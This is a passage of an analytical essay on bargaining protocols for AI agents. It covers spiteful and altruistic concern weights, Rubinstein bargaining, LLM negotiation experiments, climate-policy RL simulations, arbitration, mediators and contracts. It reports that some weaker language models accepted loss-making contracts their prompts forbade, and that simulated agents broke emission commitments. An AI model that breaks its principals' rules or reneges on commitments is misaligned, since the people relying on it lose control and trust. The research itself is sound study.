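Besides telling its agent to understate its concern, a principal can train the agent to have whatever weight on the other side's points gets it the best deal. Suppose A's principal cares only about points. Under the Nash solution with total utilities, a selfish A gets 50 points from a selfish B, and an A trained to put a weight of −0.25 on B's points gets 60. This A is honest about its preferences, since it really would refuse 15 points, which its principal would gladly take. Economists call this strategic delegation. The principal gains by sending a delegate with different preferences, because the delegate's refusals are credible and the principal's own would not be.

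Bolle and Otto reason that, as long as a deal remains possible, each player does best by being as spiteful as it can, and only the risk of disagreement limits its spite. *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences* (2021) finds the same effect in alternating-offers bargaining, which has no arbitrator.

If both principals train spiteful agents, neither gains. Two agents with weights of −0.25 split the points 50–50, just as two selfish agents would, but each refuses anything below 20 points. At −0.9, each refuses anything below 47.4. They can still agree on an even split if they can divide the points as finely as they like. But if the only deals on offer are 60–40 and 40–60, two agents with weights below −2/3 will never agree, because the one offered 40 points would rather have no deal than let the other have 60.

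Markets with more traders can break down at milder levels of spite. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) gives an example with two traders on each side. All four choose how much of their own good to offer, and the ratio of the total offers sets the price. Both traders on one side place a weight of −0.5 on each trader on the other side, and those traders are selfish. The only equilibrium is no trade, although trading would bring large gains. An equilibrium with trade does exist if all four traders are selfish, or if they care about the opposite side.

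Spite also has to be visible to be useful. If B can't tell what weight A has, the weight can't influence what B concedes, and A just turns down deals that its principal wanted. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) studied which preferences survive evolution when nobody can see anyone else's. Mixtures of selfishness and a kind of morality stood out as stable, where morality means doing what would have the best material results if everyone did it. This result is only suggestive, because training by a principal isn't evolution, but it doesn't support hidden spite.

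Agents that can choose their partners may do better by being altruistic. Montero's *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games* studies a game in which players compete for bargaining partners and chance decides who makes the next proposal. If the players are patient enough, the most altruistic one earns the highest material payoff. This advantage shrinks as they become more patient and disappears when they are perfectly patient. A company that trains one negotiator for all purposes therefore can't assume that the best weight to put on others' payoffs when bargaining with a single fixed partner will also work when players compete for partners.

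### Agents that act for each other

Concern for others can also enter through how agents choose their actions, without changing their preferences. In a Berge equilibrium, each agent's partners together do the best they can for that agent, given what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces mutual cooperation. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (August 2026), Savva, Lombardi and Jain call this behaviour strategic altruism and prove that it makes the designer's job harder.

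A designer who doesn't know the agents' preferences wants a protocol whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones a chosen rule selects, whatever those preferences are. Savva and colleagues allow every strict ranking of the outcomes and require only that the rule never select an outcome when everyone strictly prefers some other one. They prove that any such rule that a protocol can implement in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, meaning it always selects the favourite outcome of one fixed agent. They also prove that every rule that can be implemented for strategic altruists can be implemented for self-interested agents.

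One example has three agents and three outcomes, a, b and c. Agent 1 acts as king-maker and names agent 2 or agent 3, who then chooses the outcome. Agent 1 ranks the outcomes a, c, b, agent 2 ranks them a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. The rule should allow a and b, the favourites of agents 2 and 3. Suppose some protocol achieved this with strategic altruists. Suppose also that agents 1 and 2 send their messages from the equilibrium that leads to b, while agent 3 sends its message from the equilibrium that leads to a. In a Berge equilibrium, the others are already doing their best for agent 1 given its message, so changing their messages can't give it anything better than b. Since b is agent 1's worst outcome, the result must be b. By the same reasoning, the result must also be a, because a is agent 3's worst outcome. The same messages can't produce both outcomes, so no protocol can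 implement the rule with strategic altruists.

The theorem has less to do with concern weights than its title suggests, because an agent with a weight of 0.25 still maximises its own total utility, whereas a strategic altruist maximises its partners'. With two agents, strategic altruists are no harder to design for than selfish ones, and Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler showed in 1978 that selfish pairs face the same dictatorship result. That result doesn't apply to the 100-point split because both agents are known to want more points, which rules out most preference rankings. Savva and colleagues cite mostly favourable findings about agents whose preferences include concern for others. For example, Serkan Kucuksenel found in 2012 that more altruistic agents tend to provide public goods at closer to the efficient level.

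### Whether the concern should count

The main argument for leaving concern out is that including it counts some interests twice. If A gives B's points a weight of 0.25, each point B receives adds 1 to the utilitarian sum through B and another 0.25 through A. The bias grows with the number of agents who care about the recipient. If nine agents each give a tenth agent's points a weight of 0.25, a point for the tenth adds 3.25 to the sum, so an arbitrator maximising the sum would favour popular agents.

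Ng (1999) argues that a social evaluation should ignore concern for others unless someone is happier because another person is doing well. Ng would include that happiness because it is a real benefit, whereas merely wanting the other person to do well is not. If A merely cares about B's success, the egalitarian split is 50–50. If B's success makes A better off by a quarter of a point for each point B receives, the split that leaves them equally well off is 42.9–57.1, which gives A 7.1 points less. The reward function contains 0.25 in both cases, so the arbitrator would have to ask the principal what the number represents.

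Suppose A's principal owns a quarter of B's business and collects a quarter of B's points. With a weight of 0.25, the Nash solution gives A 33.3 points and B 66.7. A's principal then collects 16.7 of B's points, which leaves both sides with 50. If the 0.25 stands for concern alone, B keeps all 66.7. A financial stake belongs in the material payoffs so that it is counted only once.

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the utilitarian rule, would also leave concern out. In 1977 he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice because, he argued, goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he excluded all external preferences, meaning preferences about what happens to other people, from the social utility function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in slides published by the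 Future of Life Institute (2019), proposes a narrower exclusion, in which AI systems that serve many people give no weight to sadism, pride and envy.

The narrower exclusion, which treats negative weights as zero and keeps positive ones, removes the advantage of spite but still penalizes caring. In the 100-point split, the Nash solution then gives a spiteful A 50 points and a caring A 33.3, a third less. If the arbitrator excludes both kinds of weight, A gets 50 in either case.

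The reply is that a principal's concern for others is one of its real interests. A charity that negotiates with a clinic it supports wants the clinic to do well, and an arbitrator who ignores this misunderstands what the charity wants. Part of the argument comes from Harsanyi himself, who insists that parents who make sacrifices for their children usually do so for the children's sake and not for their own pleasure. He would count such desires when judging how well a parent's life is going. He excludes them only when adding up everyone's interests, including the children's.

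The 100-point split is a problem for this reply. At 50–50, a charity with a weight of 0.25 has a total utility of 62.5, including its concern for the other party. If the Nash solution counts this concern, the charity gets 33.3 points and its total utility falls to 50, so it is worse off by its own standards. For a principal with a weight of −0.25, counting the concern raises total utility from 37.5 to 50. The rule therefore harms parties that care about others and helps spiteful ones, so it is hard to defend as respect for anyone's interests.

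The reply is much stronger when the total isn't fixed. In the concert game, where the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, suppose the first agent is selfish and the second has a concern weight of 0.75. The second agent's total utility is then 4 from Bach, 3.5 from Stravinsky and 3.75 from a fair coin flip, so both agents prefer Bach. An arbitrator who applied the Nash solution to material payoffs would flip the coin anyway and leave both of them worse off. *Family Bargaining with Altruism* makes the related point that altruism shrinks the set of possible solutions in cooperative bargaining models generally. The same problem arises in the 100-point split if one agent's weight exceeds 1, as a devoted parent's might, and the other's is below 1, because both then want the second agent to have all the points.

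Measured concern probably does not always reflect a stable interest, either. Bolle and Otto reanalysed a bargaining experiment in which one player had a much better fallback than the other. They could account for most of the results by assuming that both players were spiteful, with concern weights between −0.7 and −1.2 for the weaker player and between −0.2 and −0.7 for the stronger one. Using the same weights for a second experiment, they predicted that the advantaged players would get 53% of the total on average. Those players got about 57%, which was less than the 60% that selfish bargaining would have given them, but the difference was smaller than predicted. If people become more spiteful when they are in a weak position, an arbitrator who counts their spite is responding to their position as much as to anything they value.

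A sensible compromise is to use concern for others only to discard any outcome when both agents prefer the same alternative, and then to apply the fairness rule to the material payoffs of the remaining outcomes. In the 100-point split with weights below 1, this discards nothing and gives 50–50. In the concert game with the caring second agent, it leaves only Bach. The second agent has no reason to hide its concern in that game, because claiming to be selfish would bring back the coin flip, which it likes less than Bach.

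An agent can still be spiteful when the rule ignores spite. Under a 50–50 split, an agent with a weight of −1.5 has a total utility of −25 and would rather have no deal. An arbitrator that ignores spite therefore needs either the power to bind the agents to its decision or an agreement among the principals not to train spiteful agents.

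## Choosing a protocol in which agents make the offers

A designer can tell an arbitrator to ignore spite and altruism, but can't exclude them when the agents bargain directly, because each agent accepts or refuses offers according to its own total utility. The designer still has a lot of influence through the rules: who may propose, how many offers are allowed, the penalty for delay, whether an offer covers one issue or several, and what ends the talks.

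### Who proposes, and how many times

If A makes a single offer to divide the 100 points, as in the ultimatum game, a selfish B accepts anything above zero, so A keeps nearly everything. Extra rounds don't help B if only A may propose, because refusing brings another offer from A.

B does better if the agents take turns making offers. Suppose every refusal shrinks the remaining points by a tenth (a discount factor of 0.9). If there can be only two offers, B makes the last one and can claim all 90 remaining points, so A has to offer B 90 at the start and keeps 10. If there can be three, A makes the last one and can claim all 81 remaining points. B would then have to offer A 81 of the 90 points in the second round, keeping 9, so A can open by offering B 9 and keep 91.

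This table shows what A gets from a selfish B when A makes the first offer and is selfish too.

| Protocol | A's points |
|---|---|
| Only A makes offers | 100 |
| Turns, at most 2 offers | 10 |
| Turns, at most 3 offers | 91 |
| Turns, at most 10 offers | 34.3 |
| Turns, no limit | 52.6 |
| A coin flip picks each proposer, no limit | 55 |

A training program usually needs to cap the number of rounds so that an episode can't run forever. The cap favours whoever makes the last offer. With a cap of ten rounds, B gets almost twice as much as A. A designer who doesn't want this can instead end the talks at random, with the same small probability after each refusal.

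### Rubinstein's alternating offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the version with no limit in 1982. Many splits look like equilibria but depend on a player planning to refuse offers it ought to accept. Suppose B plans to refuse anything below 80 points, and A, expecting this, offers 80. If A offered 75 instead, B ought to accept, because a refusal would leave only 90 points to split, and 80% of those is 72.

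Rubinstein therefore required each agent's plan to be its best choice at every stage of the talks, including after an offer it did not expect. Only one split meets this requirement. Let M be the most that A can get under such plans when it opens. After two refusals, A opens the same game again with 81% of the points, so the most it can get there is 0.81M. In the second round, B never has to leave A more than 0.81M of the 90 points that remain, so B can secure at least 90 − 0.81M. A must offer B at least that much at the start, and so keeps at most 10 + 0.81M. M is therefore at most 10 + 0.81M, which means it is at most 10/0.19, or about 52.6. The same steps, starting from the least that A can get, show that A also gets at least this much.

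The first proposer gets 52.6 points and the other agent gets 47.4. They agree at once, so they lose nothing to delay, but the threat of that loss determines the split.

Now suppose A gives B's points a weight of 0.25 and B is selfish. Let s be A's share when A proposes, and t its share when B proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and waiting one round to make its own proposal. For B, facing A's offer, this means

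100 − s = 0.9(100 − t)

and for A, facing B's offer,

t + 0.25(100 − t) = 0.9[s + 0.25(100 − s)]

The solution is s = 36.8 and t = 29.8. Whether A goes first or second, it gets less than a selfish agent would, because a refusal would destroy a tenth of B's points as well as a tenth of A's own. A gains 7 points by going first, compared with 5.3 for a selfish agent.

The two conditions also explain the link with the Nash solution. Moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's total utility by 0.9 (from 52.6 to 47.4) and divides B's by 0.9 (from 63.2 to 70.2), so the product of the two utilities is the same at both proposals. The Nash solution, which maximizes this product, lies between them and gives A 33.3 points. The less delay reduces the agents' utilities, the closer both proposals are to the Nash solution. With a discount factor of 0.99, A gets 33.7 points if it proposes first and 33.0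 if B does.

Equally patient agents thus end up close to the Nash solution for their total utilities. A designer who followed the argument for leaving concern out of the rule and wants a 50–50 split can't get it from this protocol by speeding up the talks. Drawing lots to decide who makes the first offer doesn't help either, because it removes only the first-mover advantage.

### Unequal patience and outside options

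Patience matters much more than the right to go first once the agents differ in it. If two selfish agents have discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, the first proposer, A, gets

100(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

When both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 52.6. If A's factor rises to 0.99 and B's stays at 0.9, A gets 91.7. A principal can therefore gain by deploying an agent more patient than itself, as it can by deploying a spiteful one, provided the other side can see that the agent is patient and believes it.

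In reinforcement learning, engineers often choose the discount factor to keep training stable. If each offer takes one time step, the discount factor also determines how patient the agent is in bargaining. Two teams that picked 0.99 and 0.9 for reasons unrelated to bargaining would unintentionally create a very lopsided negotiation.

Whether an agent's alternatives affect the deal depends on how the talks can end. Suppose A could earn 30 points elsewhere, which raises its share under the Nash solution from 50 to 65. If delay shrinks the points and A can leave only by choice, the 30 points change nothing, because A already gets 47.4 when B proposes and B knows that A won't walk out. If instead delay doesn't shrink the points, but each refusal has a one-in-ten chance of ending the talks and leaving A with its 30 points, A gets 66.8 when it proposes and 63.2 when B does. A designer who wants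 alternatives to influence the deal as they do in the Nash formula should use a protocol in which each refusal risks ending the talks.

### Language models against the benchmark

Language models often reach a deal but take longer than the theory predicts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract. Buyer and seller took turns for at most ten rounds, and each offer named a quantity and a payment. The quantity determined the total profit to be shared, and the payment divided it. Both sides knew both discount factors, but only the buyer knew whether demand averaged 80 units or 40.

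Private information makes some delay rational. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side chooses its best action given its beliefs and revises those beliefs after seeing the other's offers. In this equilibrium, a seller that makes the first offer proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts. The equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average across all the settings.

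In the 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The pairs reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds. Their contracts captured 95.4% of the available profit before the charge for delay and 66.2% after it, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Delay alone reduced the share captured by 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on the patience setting. One reason is that sellers opened at about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of making an offer that would separate the two kinds of buyer.

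The discount factors behind that loss were numbers in a prompt, and a round between two models takes seconds. A company would lose close to a third of the profit only if each round really did reduce it substantially, for example because a manager had to approve every offer.

Making the first offer barely affected the buyers' share. They got 54.1% of the profit when they made it and 52.8% when they didn't. For bargaining without private information, Rubinstein's formula predicts an average gap of 8 percentage points across the same discount factors. The models probably lost the first-mover advantage by bargaining into the third round.

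Patience moved the split, but less than the equilibrium predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but the models gave it 70.9%. With the discount factors reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% and its actual share was 40.2%. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares to patience, but the four variables in that analysis explained only 15% of the total variation.

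Much of the rest depended on who made the model. In self-play, buyers averaged 70% of the profit with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's. The protocol was the same throughout, so these differences come from the agents. Liang and Xu also changed the protocol by banning messages and allowing only numerical offers. Buyers using GPT-5-mini then got 51.3% instead of 41.9%, while results for two of the three Gemini models shifted toward the seller. A designer therefore can't assume that a rule change will favour the same side for every model.

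The weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, although their prompts forbade it, while the strongest tier never did. Liang and Xu therefore recommend that software check a deal's profit before a weaker model can accept it. If the agents care about others, the designer also has to decide which payoff to check. If A's concern weight is 0.25, a deal in which A loses 10 points and B gains 50 is worth −10 + 0.25 × 50 = 2.5 to A, yet A's principal may want the software to block it.

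### Offers that cover several issues

When a deal has several parts, agents can gain by conceding on what matters less to them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* with two goods, 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Each agent gets 150 if they split both goods evenly, but 200 if each takes all of the good it prefers. Agents that settle one good at a time face something like the 100-point split twice and are likely to end up near 150. Offers that cover both goods let each agent give up the good it values less in return for more of the other.

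Albayaydh and Zhao studied two standards that companies use to connect AI agents. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Neither defines a valid offer in a negotiation or ensures an efficient deal. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote rules for alternating offers on top of A2A and a program that returns any rule-breaking message to its sender. They compared free conversation, structured offers, and structured offers with the checking program, and ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models.

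| Model | Protocol | Recorded agreements | Share of best total value, when agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% |

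Structured offers helped the agents reach agreement less than the table suggests. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two contained agreements their software had missed. Structured offers are still useful because they make clear what the agents agreed to, but they didn't make the smaller model a much better trader. An even split of both goods would score 75%, and the smaller model barely beat that under any protocol. The checks made results more consistent, cutting the standard deviation of the smaller model's scores from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points and the larger model's from 6.6 to 5.8.

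Checking proposals helps only if the rules are good. One published rule requires that the two agents' latest claims to each good add up to no more than the whole. Read literally, this stops an agent from answering a demand for 60% of a good with a demand for 50%, so the first agent to claim a large share would win most of the bargaining before the other could reply. Another rule stops an agent from making its offer worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason, which discourages ordinary concessions. A designer who wants to leave strategy to the agents should drop both rules.

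Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. The item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 60 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1's did so only once in 30 auctions. Any of Llama 3.1's winning bids, which ranged from 75 to 100, would have won at the same price if the runner-up bid its true value of 65, though Albayaydh and Zhao treat the mismatches as a striking failure of the smaller model.

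Agreement was much harder to reach with a third agent. All three had to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks within six rounds, and they did so in one of 24 attempts. This suggests that requiring unanimous, exact agreement is too demanding for small models, but it doesn't show whether structure helps, because a coding error gave every condition the same instructions. Albayaydh and Zhao propose trying majority acceptance or more rounds next.

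### Promises that agents may not keep

Climate agreements add the problem of compliance, because a country pays for its own emission cuts while everyone shares the benefit. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied this with RICE-N, a simulation of the world's climate and economy in which each region is a reinforcement-learning agent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), each time step covers five years. A region chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and which tariffs to charge, and its reward depends on its own consumption per person. All the regions use one neural network with different inputs, so the agents learned together.

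Zhang and colleagues compared two protocols. In bilateral negotiation, each region tells every other region what emission cut it promises and what cut it asks for in return. The recipient accepts or refuses, and each region commits to the largest cut in any deal it accepted. In the climate club, regions propose a common minimum cut, and those that accept form a club. Outsiders face tariffs that grow with the gap between their cuts and the club's.

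Compared with no negotiation, both protocols substantially reduced warming and spread the costs of cutting emissions more equally, with a small drop in production. Rawat notes that the two protocols led to materially different climate and economic outcomes in the same simulated economy. This is better evidence about protocols than a comparison of language models would be, because the training method and the economy stayed the same. But the agents were trained separately under each protocol, so the differences also reflect what each protocol made easier to learn.

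In an earlier study, *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level*, Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) introduced the club protocol and simulated about a century. Warming reached 4.43°C with no protocol and 2.09°C with the club protocol. It reached 3.20°C when they added a step to the club protocol in which regions could decide not to honour their commitments.

Allowing regions to defect thus removed almost half of the club's benefit. In the basic version, an accepted commitment limits which actions the simulator allows, much as contracts do for agents playing the board game Diplomacy. A region can avoid large cuts only by refusing them or by proposing small ones. Wozny and colleagues also found that RICE-N's tariffs did not affect rewards as intended. Their 2.09°C result is therefore stronger evidence for binding commitments than for using tariffs to enforce them.

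Poorer regions don't necessarily pay less when costs are more equal. Across 40 runs of the version with defection, Wozny and colleagues found that regions with less capital paid slightly more to cut emissions (a correlation of −0.26), and regions with carbon-intensive economies paid far more (0.94). Rawat reports a related warning from Zhang and colleagues that, without redistribution or shared technology, a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions.

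A protocol can also reduce warming while leaving the agents worse off by their own rewards. In *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023), RICE-N's default negotiation reduced warming but lowered the regions' collective reward compared with no negotiation, and individual regions lost up to 20% of their utility. Either the agents learned to negotiate badly or their rewards undercounted the harm from warming. Wozny and colleagues raise the second possibility when they criticise how the model calculates climate damage.

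In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) tested penalties for broken promises with four identical agents, each with its own policy. The agents exchanged bilateral promises and requests about cutting methane, and could refuse without penalty. They ran each setting three times. Without penalties for broken promises, the total reward was between −89.50 and −88.15, below the −87.12 the agents would have received if all had made the same fixed effort. A small penalty raised the total to between −85.86 and −85.10, although agents still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty ended the violations and kept rewards similar.

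With a large penalty, agents agreed to smaller cuts. The average cut they accepted never exceeded 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.83 under the medium penalty, and the total reward fell to −88.53 in the worst run. But peak warming stayed at about 1.47°C under all three penalties, so the experiment doesn't show that the large penalty made the climate worse.

Concern for others could partly replace a penalty. In one test, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues reduced a single agent's effort while the other three kept theirs fixed. At the medium level of climate damage, the agent gained 0.09 and each of the others lost 0.09. An agent that weighted each of the others' rewards at more than a third of its own would therefore have had no reason to make this cut.

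## Using an arbitrator, a mediator or a contract

When agents bargain directly, either one can hold out for more by refusing to agree. A designer can weaken that threat by moving part of the decision out of the bargaining. An arbitrator chooses the outcome from what the agents submit. A mediator acts for any agent that hands over its decision. A contract leaves the agents free to act but changes the reward for each action.

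### Arbitration

An arbitrator might apply the Nash solution to the 100-point split and ask each agent what it would get if the talks failed. In fact, both would get nothing. But each extra point A claims raises its share by half a point, until the two claims total more than 100 and no split satisfies both agents. The agents are in effect making simultaneous demands, so the fairness rule no longer matters. For example, claims of 70 and 30 are an equilibrium that gives A 70 points. Misreported concern weights cause a similar problem.

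An arbitrator that splits the difference between two proposals does no better. A asks for everything and B offers nothing, so A gets 50 points however strong its case is.

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one proposal, and the arbitrator cannot compromise but must pick one of the two unchanged. The economist Carl Stevens proposed the idea in 1966, and Major League Baseball uses it for salary disputes. Suppose the arbitrator picks whichever proposal is closer to its own view of A's fair share, and the agents know only that this view is equally likely to lie anywhere from 30 to 70 points. In equilibrium, A asks for 70, B proposes 30 for A, and each wins half the time, so A averages 50. If B still proposed 30, A would average only 48.75 by asking for either 80, which would win 37.5% of the time, or 60, which would win 62.5% of the time.

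The more the agents know about the arbitrator's view, the more moderate their proposals become. If they know it lies between 45 and 55, they propose 55 and 45. The rule's weak point is that the arbitrator can't choose 50–50 even if it thinks that is right. The rule is meant to encourage settlement before arbitration, and people who dislike risk have a reason to settle because it avoids the gamble. But a risk-neutral agent, such as one trained by policy gradient on raw points, values a coin flip between 70 and 30 as much as a certain 50, so it has no reason to settle unless arbitration carries a points penalty.

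Binding arbitration also removes the advantage of spite, because that advantage depends on being able to refuse. The arbitrator always divides exactly 100 points, so an agent with any concern weight below 1 makes the same proposal as a selfish agent. Inequity-averse agents are more cautious because falling behind hurts them more than getting ahead helps. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, two such agents would propose 55.7 and 44.3 instead of 70 and 30.

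### Truthful mechanisms for agents that learn

These calculations assume that the agents find the equilibrium. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) designed a mechanism for agents that follow a simpler procedure called regret matching. After each round, an agent works out how much more it would have earned if it had sent a different message every time it sent its latest one. The larger this regret, the more likely the agent is to switch to that other message. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if all the agents learn this way, they approach a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents' messages may be statistically linked, but no agent would gain by replacing the message it is about to send.

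The mechanism relies on agents exposing each other's lies. Suppose the designer wants to give an item to whichever agent values it more. A values it at 80 and B at 60, and each agent reports both values. If B reports that A's value is 50, B would get the item. For this case the designer prepares a test offer to sell A the item for 65. An agent that valued the item at 50 would rather have nothing, but A would rather buy it. A's honest report of its own value therefore triggers the test offer, and B pays a fine larger than anything it could gain by changing the outcome. Smaller fines and occasional lotteries give the agents a reason to report their own values honestly.

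Banerjee and colleagues prove that a designer can implement a rule in this way exactly when the necessary test offers exist. Whenever two sets of preferences should lead to different outcomes, there must be a test offer that some agent would want only if the report were false. Every correlated equilibrium then produces the outcome the rule prescribes, and nobody pays a fine. In a simulated trade between a buyer and a seller, agents using regret matching converged to the intended outcomes.

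The agents must be able to pay money and must know each other's preferences, though the designer doesn't need to know them. The theorem covers only learning procedures that lead to correlated equilibria, which independent policy-gradient training is not guaranteed to do in general.

Each agent must also care only about its own payments. A spiteful agent could break the mechanism by lying about itself to trigger a false challenge. The challenged agent pays a fine more than twice the largest difference the outcome could make to any agent. To an agent with a concern weight of −0.5, making the other agent pay that fine is worth more than anything it could lose by lying.

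### Mediators that agents can decline

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trains a mediator alongside the agents. At the start of each round, every agent decides whether to act for itself or commit to the mediator. The mediator then acts for all the agents that committed, and its actions can depend on which agents those are. The agents learn by policy gradient from their own rewards, while the mediator learns from the summed rewards of the agents it acts for.

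In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one agent defects, it earns 7 and the other loses 5. Without a mediator, both agents learned to defect more than 99% of the time. When a mediator was available, they committed to letting it act for them about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate when both agents committed and to defect on behalf of an agent that committed alone. An agent therefore loses nothing by committing, even if the other refuses.

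A mediator trained only to maximise the agents' total payoff can drive agents away. Ivanov and colleagues changed the game so that mutual defection gave each agent 1 and the second agent had an extra action that gave the first agent 5 and the second nothing. This was the highest available total, so the mediator learned to choose this outcome whenever both agents committed. The second agent could get 1 by defecting, so it almost never committed, and the total fell to 2.

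Larger groups have the opposite problem, because an agent that stays out can exploit those that commit. In a game with three agents, each can contribute one unit to a pool, which doubles and is shared equally among all three. If two agents commit and the mediator contributes for them, the third gains 1.33 by staying out and only 1 by joining.

Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to the mediator's training. An agent that commits must expect at least as much reward as it would get by refusing, and an agent that refuses must not expect more than it would get by committing. The training program enforces these constraints by adjusting weights in the mediator's objective. When the first is violated, it gives more weight to the committed agent's own reward. When the second is violated, it subtracts part of the refusing agent's reward, which trains the mediator to lower that reward just enough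 to stop free-riding.

In the three-agent game, a mediator acting for only two agents should contribute with probability 0.75, which makes the third agent indifferent between joining and staying out. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.77. On a scale where 0 means no agent contributes and 1 means all contribute fully, the agents' reward rose from 0.65 to 0.89. With ten agents, it rose from almost zero to 0.83.

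In the game with the sacrifice, the constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. Both agents committed more than 98% of the time, and their total payoff reached about 4.35. The first agent's expected payoff was about 3.2, but the second's was only 1.2, barely more than the 1 each would get from mutual defection. The Nash solution would use the sacrifice one time in twelve, giving them 2.25 and 1.83. The constraints keep both agents in the arrangement, but a designer who wants the gains shared fairly also has to change what the mediator maximises.

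Agents can be more willing to commit to a mediator when the commitment lasts longer. In a two-round game, cooperating lowered the first agent's payoff by 1 in the first round and raised it by 2 in the second. The first agent committed only about 1% of the time in the first round when agents could decide again each round, but 99% of the time when one commitment covered both rounds. These are very simple games in which the best joint behaviour is obvious, and Ivanov and colleagues leave harder ones to later work.

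McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, protect the agents with a fixed rule. Each agent submits the action it would take by itself and says whether it delegates to the mediator. The mediator then looks for actions that raise the delegating agents' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted actions. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator makes both cooperate.

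Delegating an action is never worse than taking it alone when there are two agents, but with more, an agent can sometimes do better by staying out, as in the three-agent game. McAleer and colleagues compared their Pareto mediator with one that uses the delegating agents to punish anyone who refuses. They tested both in Cleanup, a game in which agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Two learning agents always delegated to the Pareto mediator but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. While they were still exploring, one usually refused, and the punishment hurt both.

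The Pareto mediator also works well even when its information about what the agents want is wrong. In a simulation of restaurant bookings, the platform predicted people's tastes from public ratings and missed a large part that was private. A central planner using those predictions often sent people to restaurants they didn't want. The Pareto mediator achieved a much higher total because people could decline its help.

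The mediator is much less useful for settling who gets what. In the concert game, the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky. If the agents submit different concerts and both delegate, they would both get nothing without help, so the mediator picks Bach, which has the larger total. The first agent therefore gets its favourite concert by insisting on it. The submitted actions serve as the disagreement point, which encourages the threats Treutlein warns about. In the 100-point split, if both agents delegate and their demands are incompatible, they would both get nothing without help, so every full division satisfies the mediator's rule equally well.

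### Contracts that move rewards

A contract can compensate an agent for doing something that benefits only others. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines a contract as a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the situation and their actions. One agent proposes the contract, and any other can veto it. If they all accept, they can still choose any action, but the transfers change the reward for each action.

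In their prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector and its partner now each lose 1.5, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both players sign because they expect to lose 1 under the contract and 2 without it.

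They prove that, with a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that meets Rubinstein's requirement of a best choice at every stage) gives the highest possible total reward. The theorem requires that the agents observe the whole situation, that one fixed agent make the proposal, and that the contract be able to depend on every situation and combination of actions. Transfers may need to be as large as the most an agent could ever earn. The contract doesn't need a record of actions if the resulting situation always reveals who deviated.

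The proposer keeps the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, A could add a signing fee of 1. B would then lose 2, the same as without a contract, and A would lose nothing. If B gives A's payoff a weight of 0.25, A can charge up to 1.67, which leaves B worse off in material terms than mutual defection would. If B's weight is −0.25, A can charge only 0.6. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting transfers to prevent unfair contracts, though this may lower the total payoff. Letting several agents make proposals can also lower the total, because an agent may use its own contract to improve its position when another proposes.

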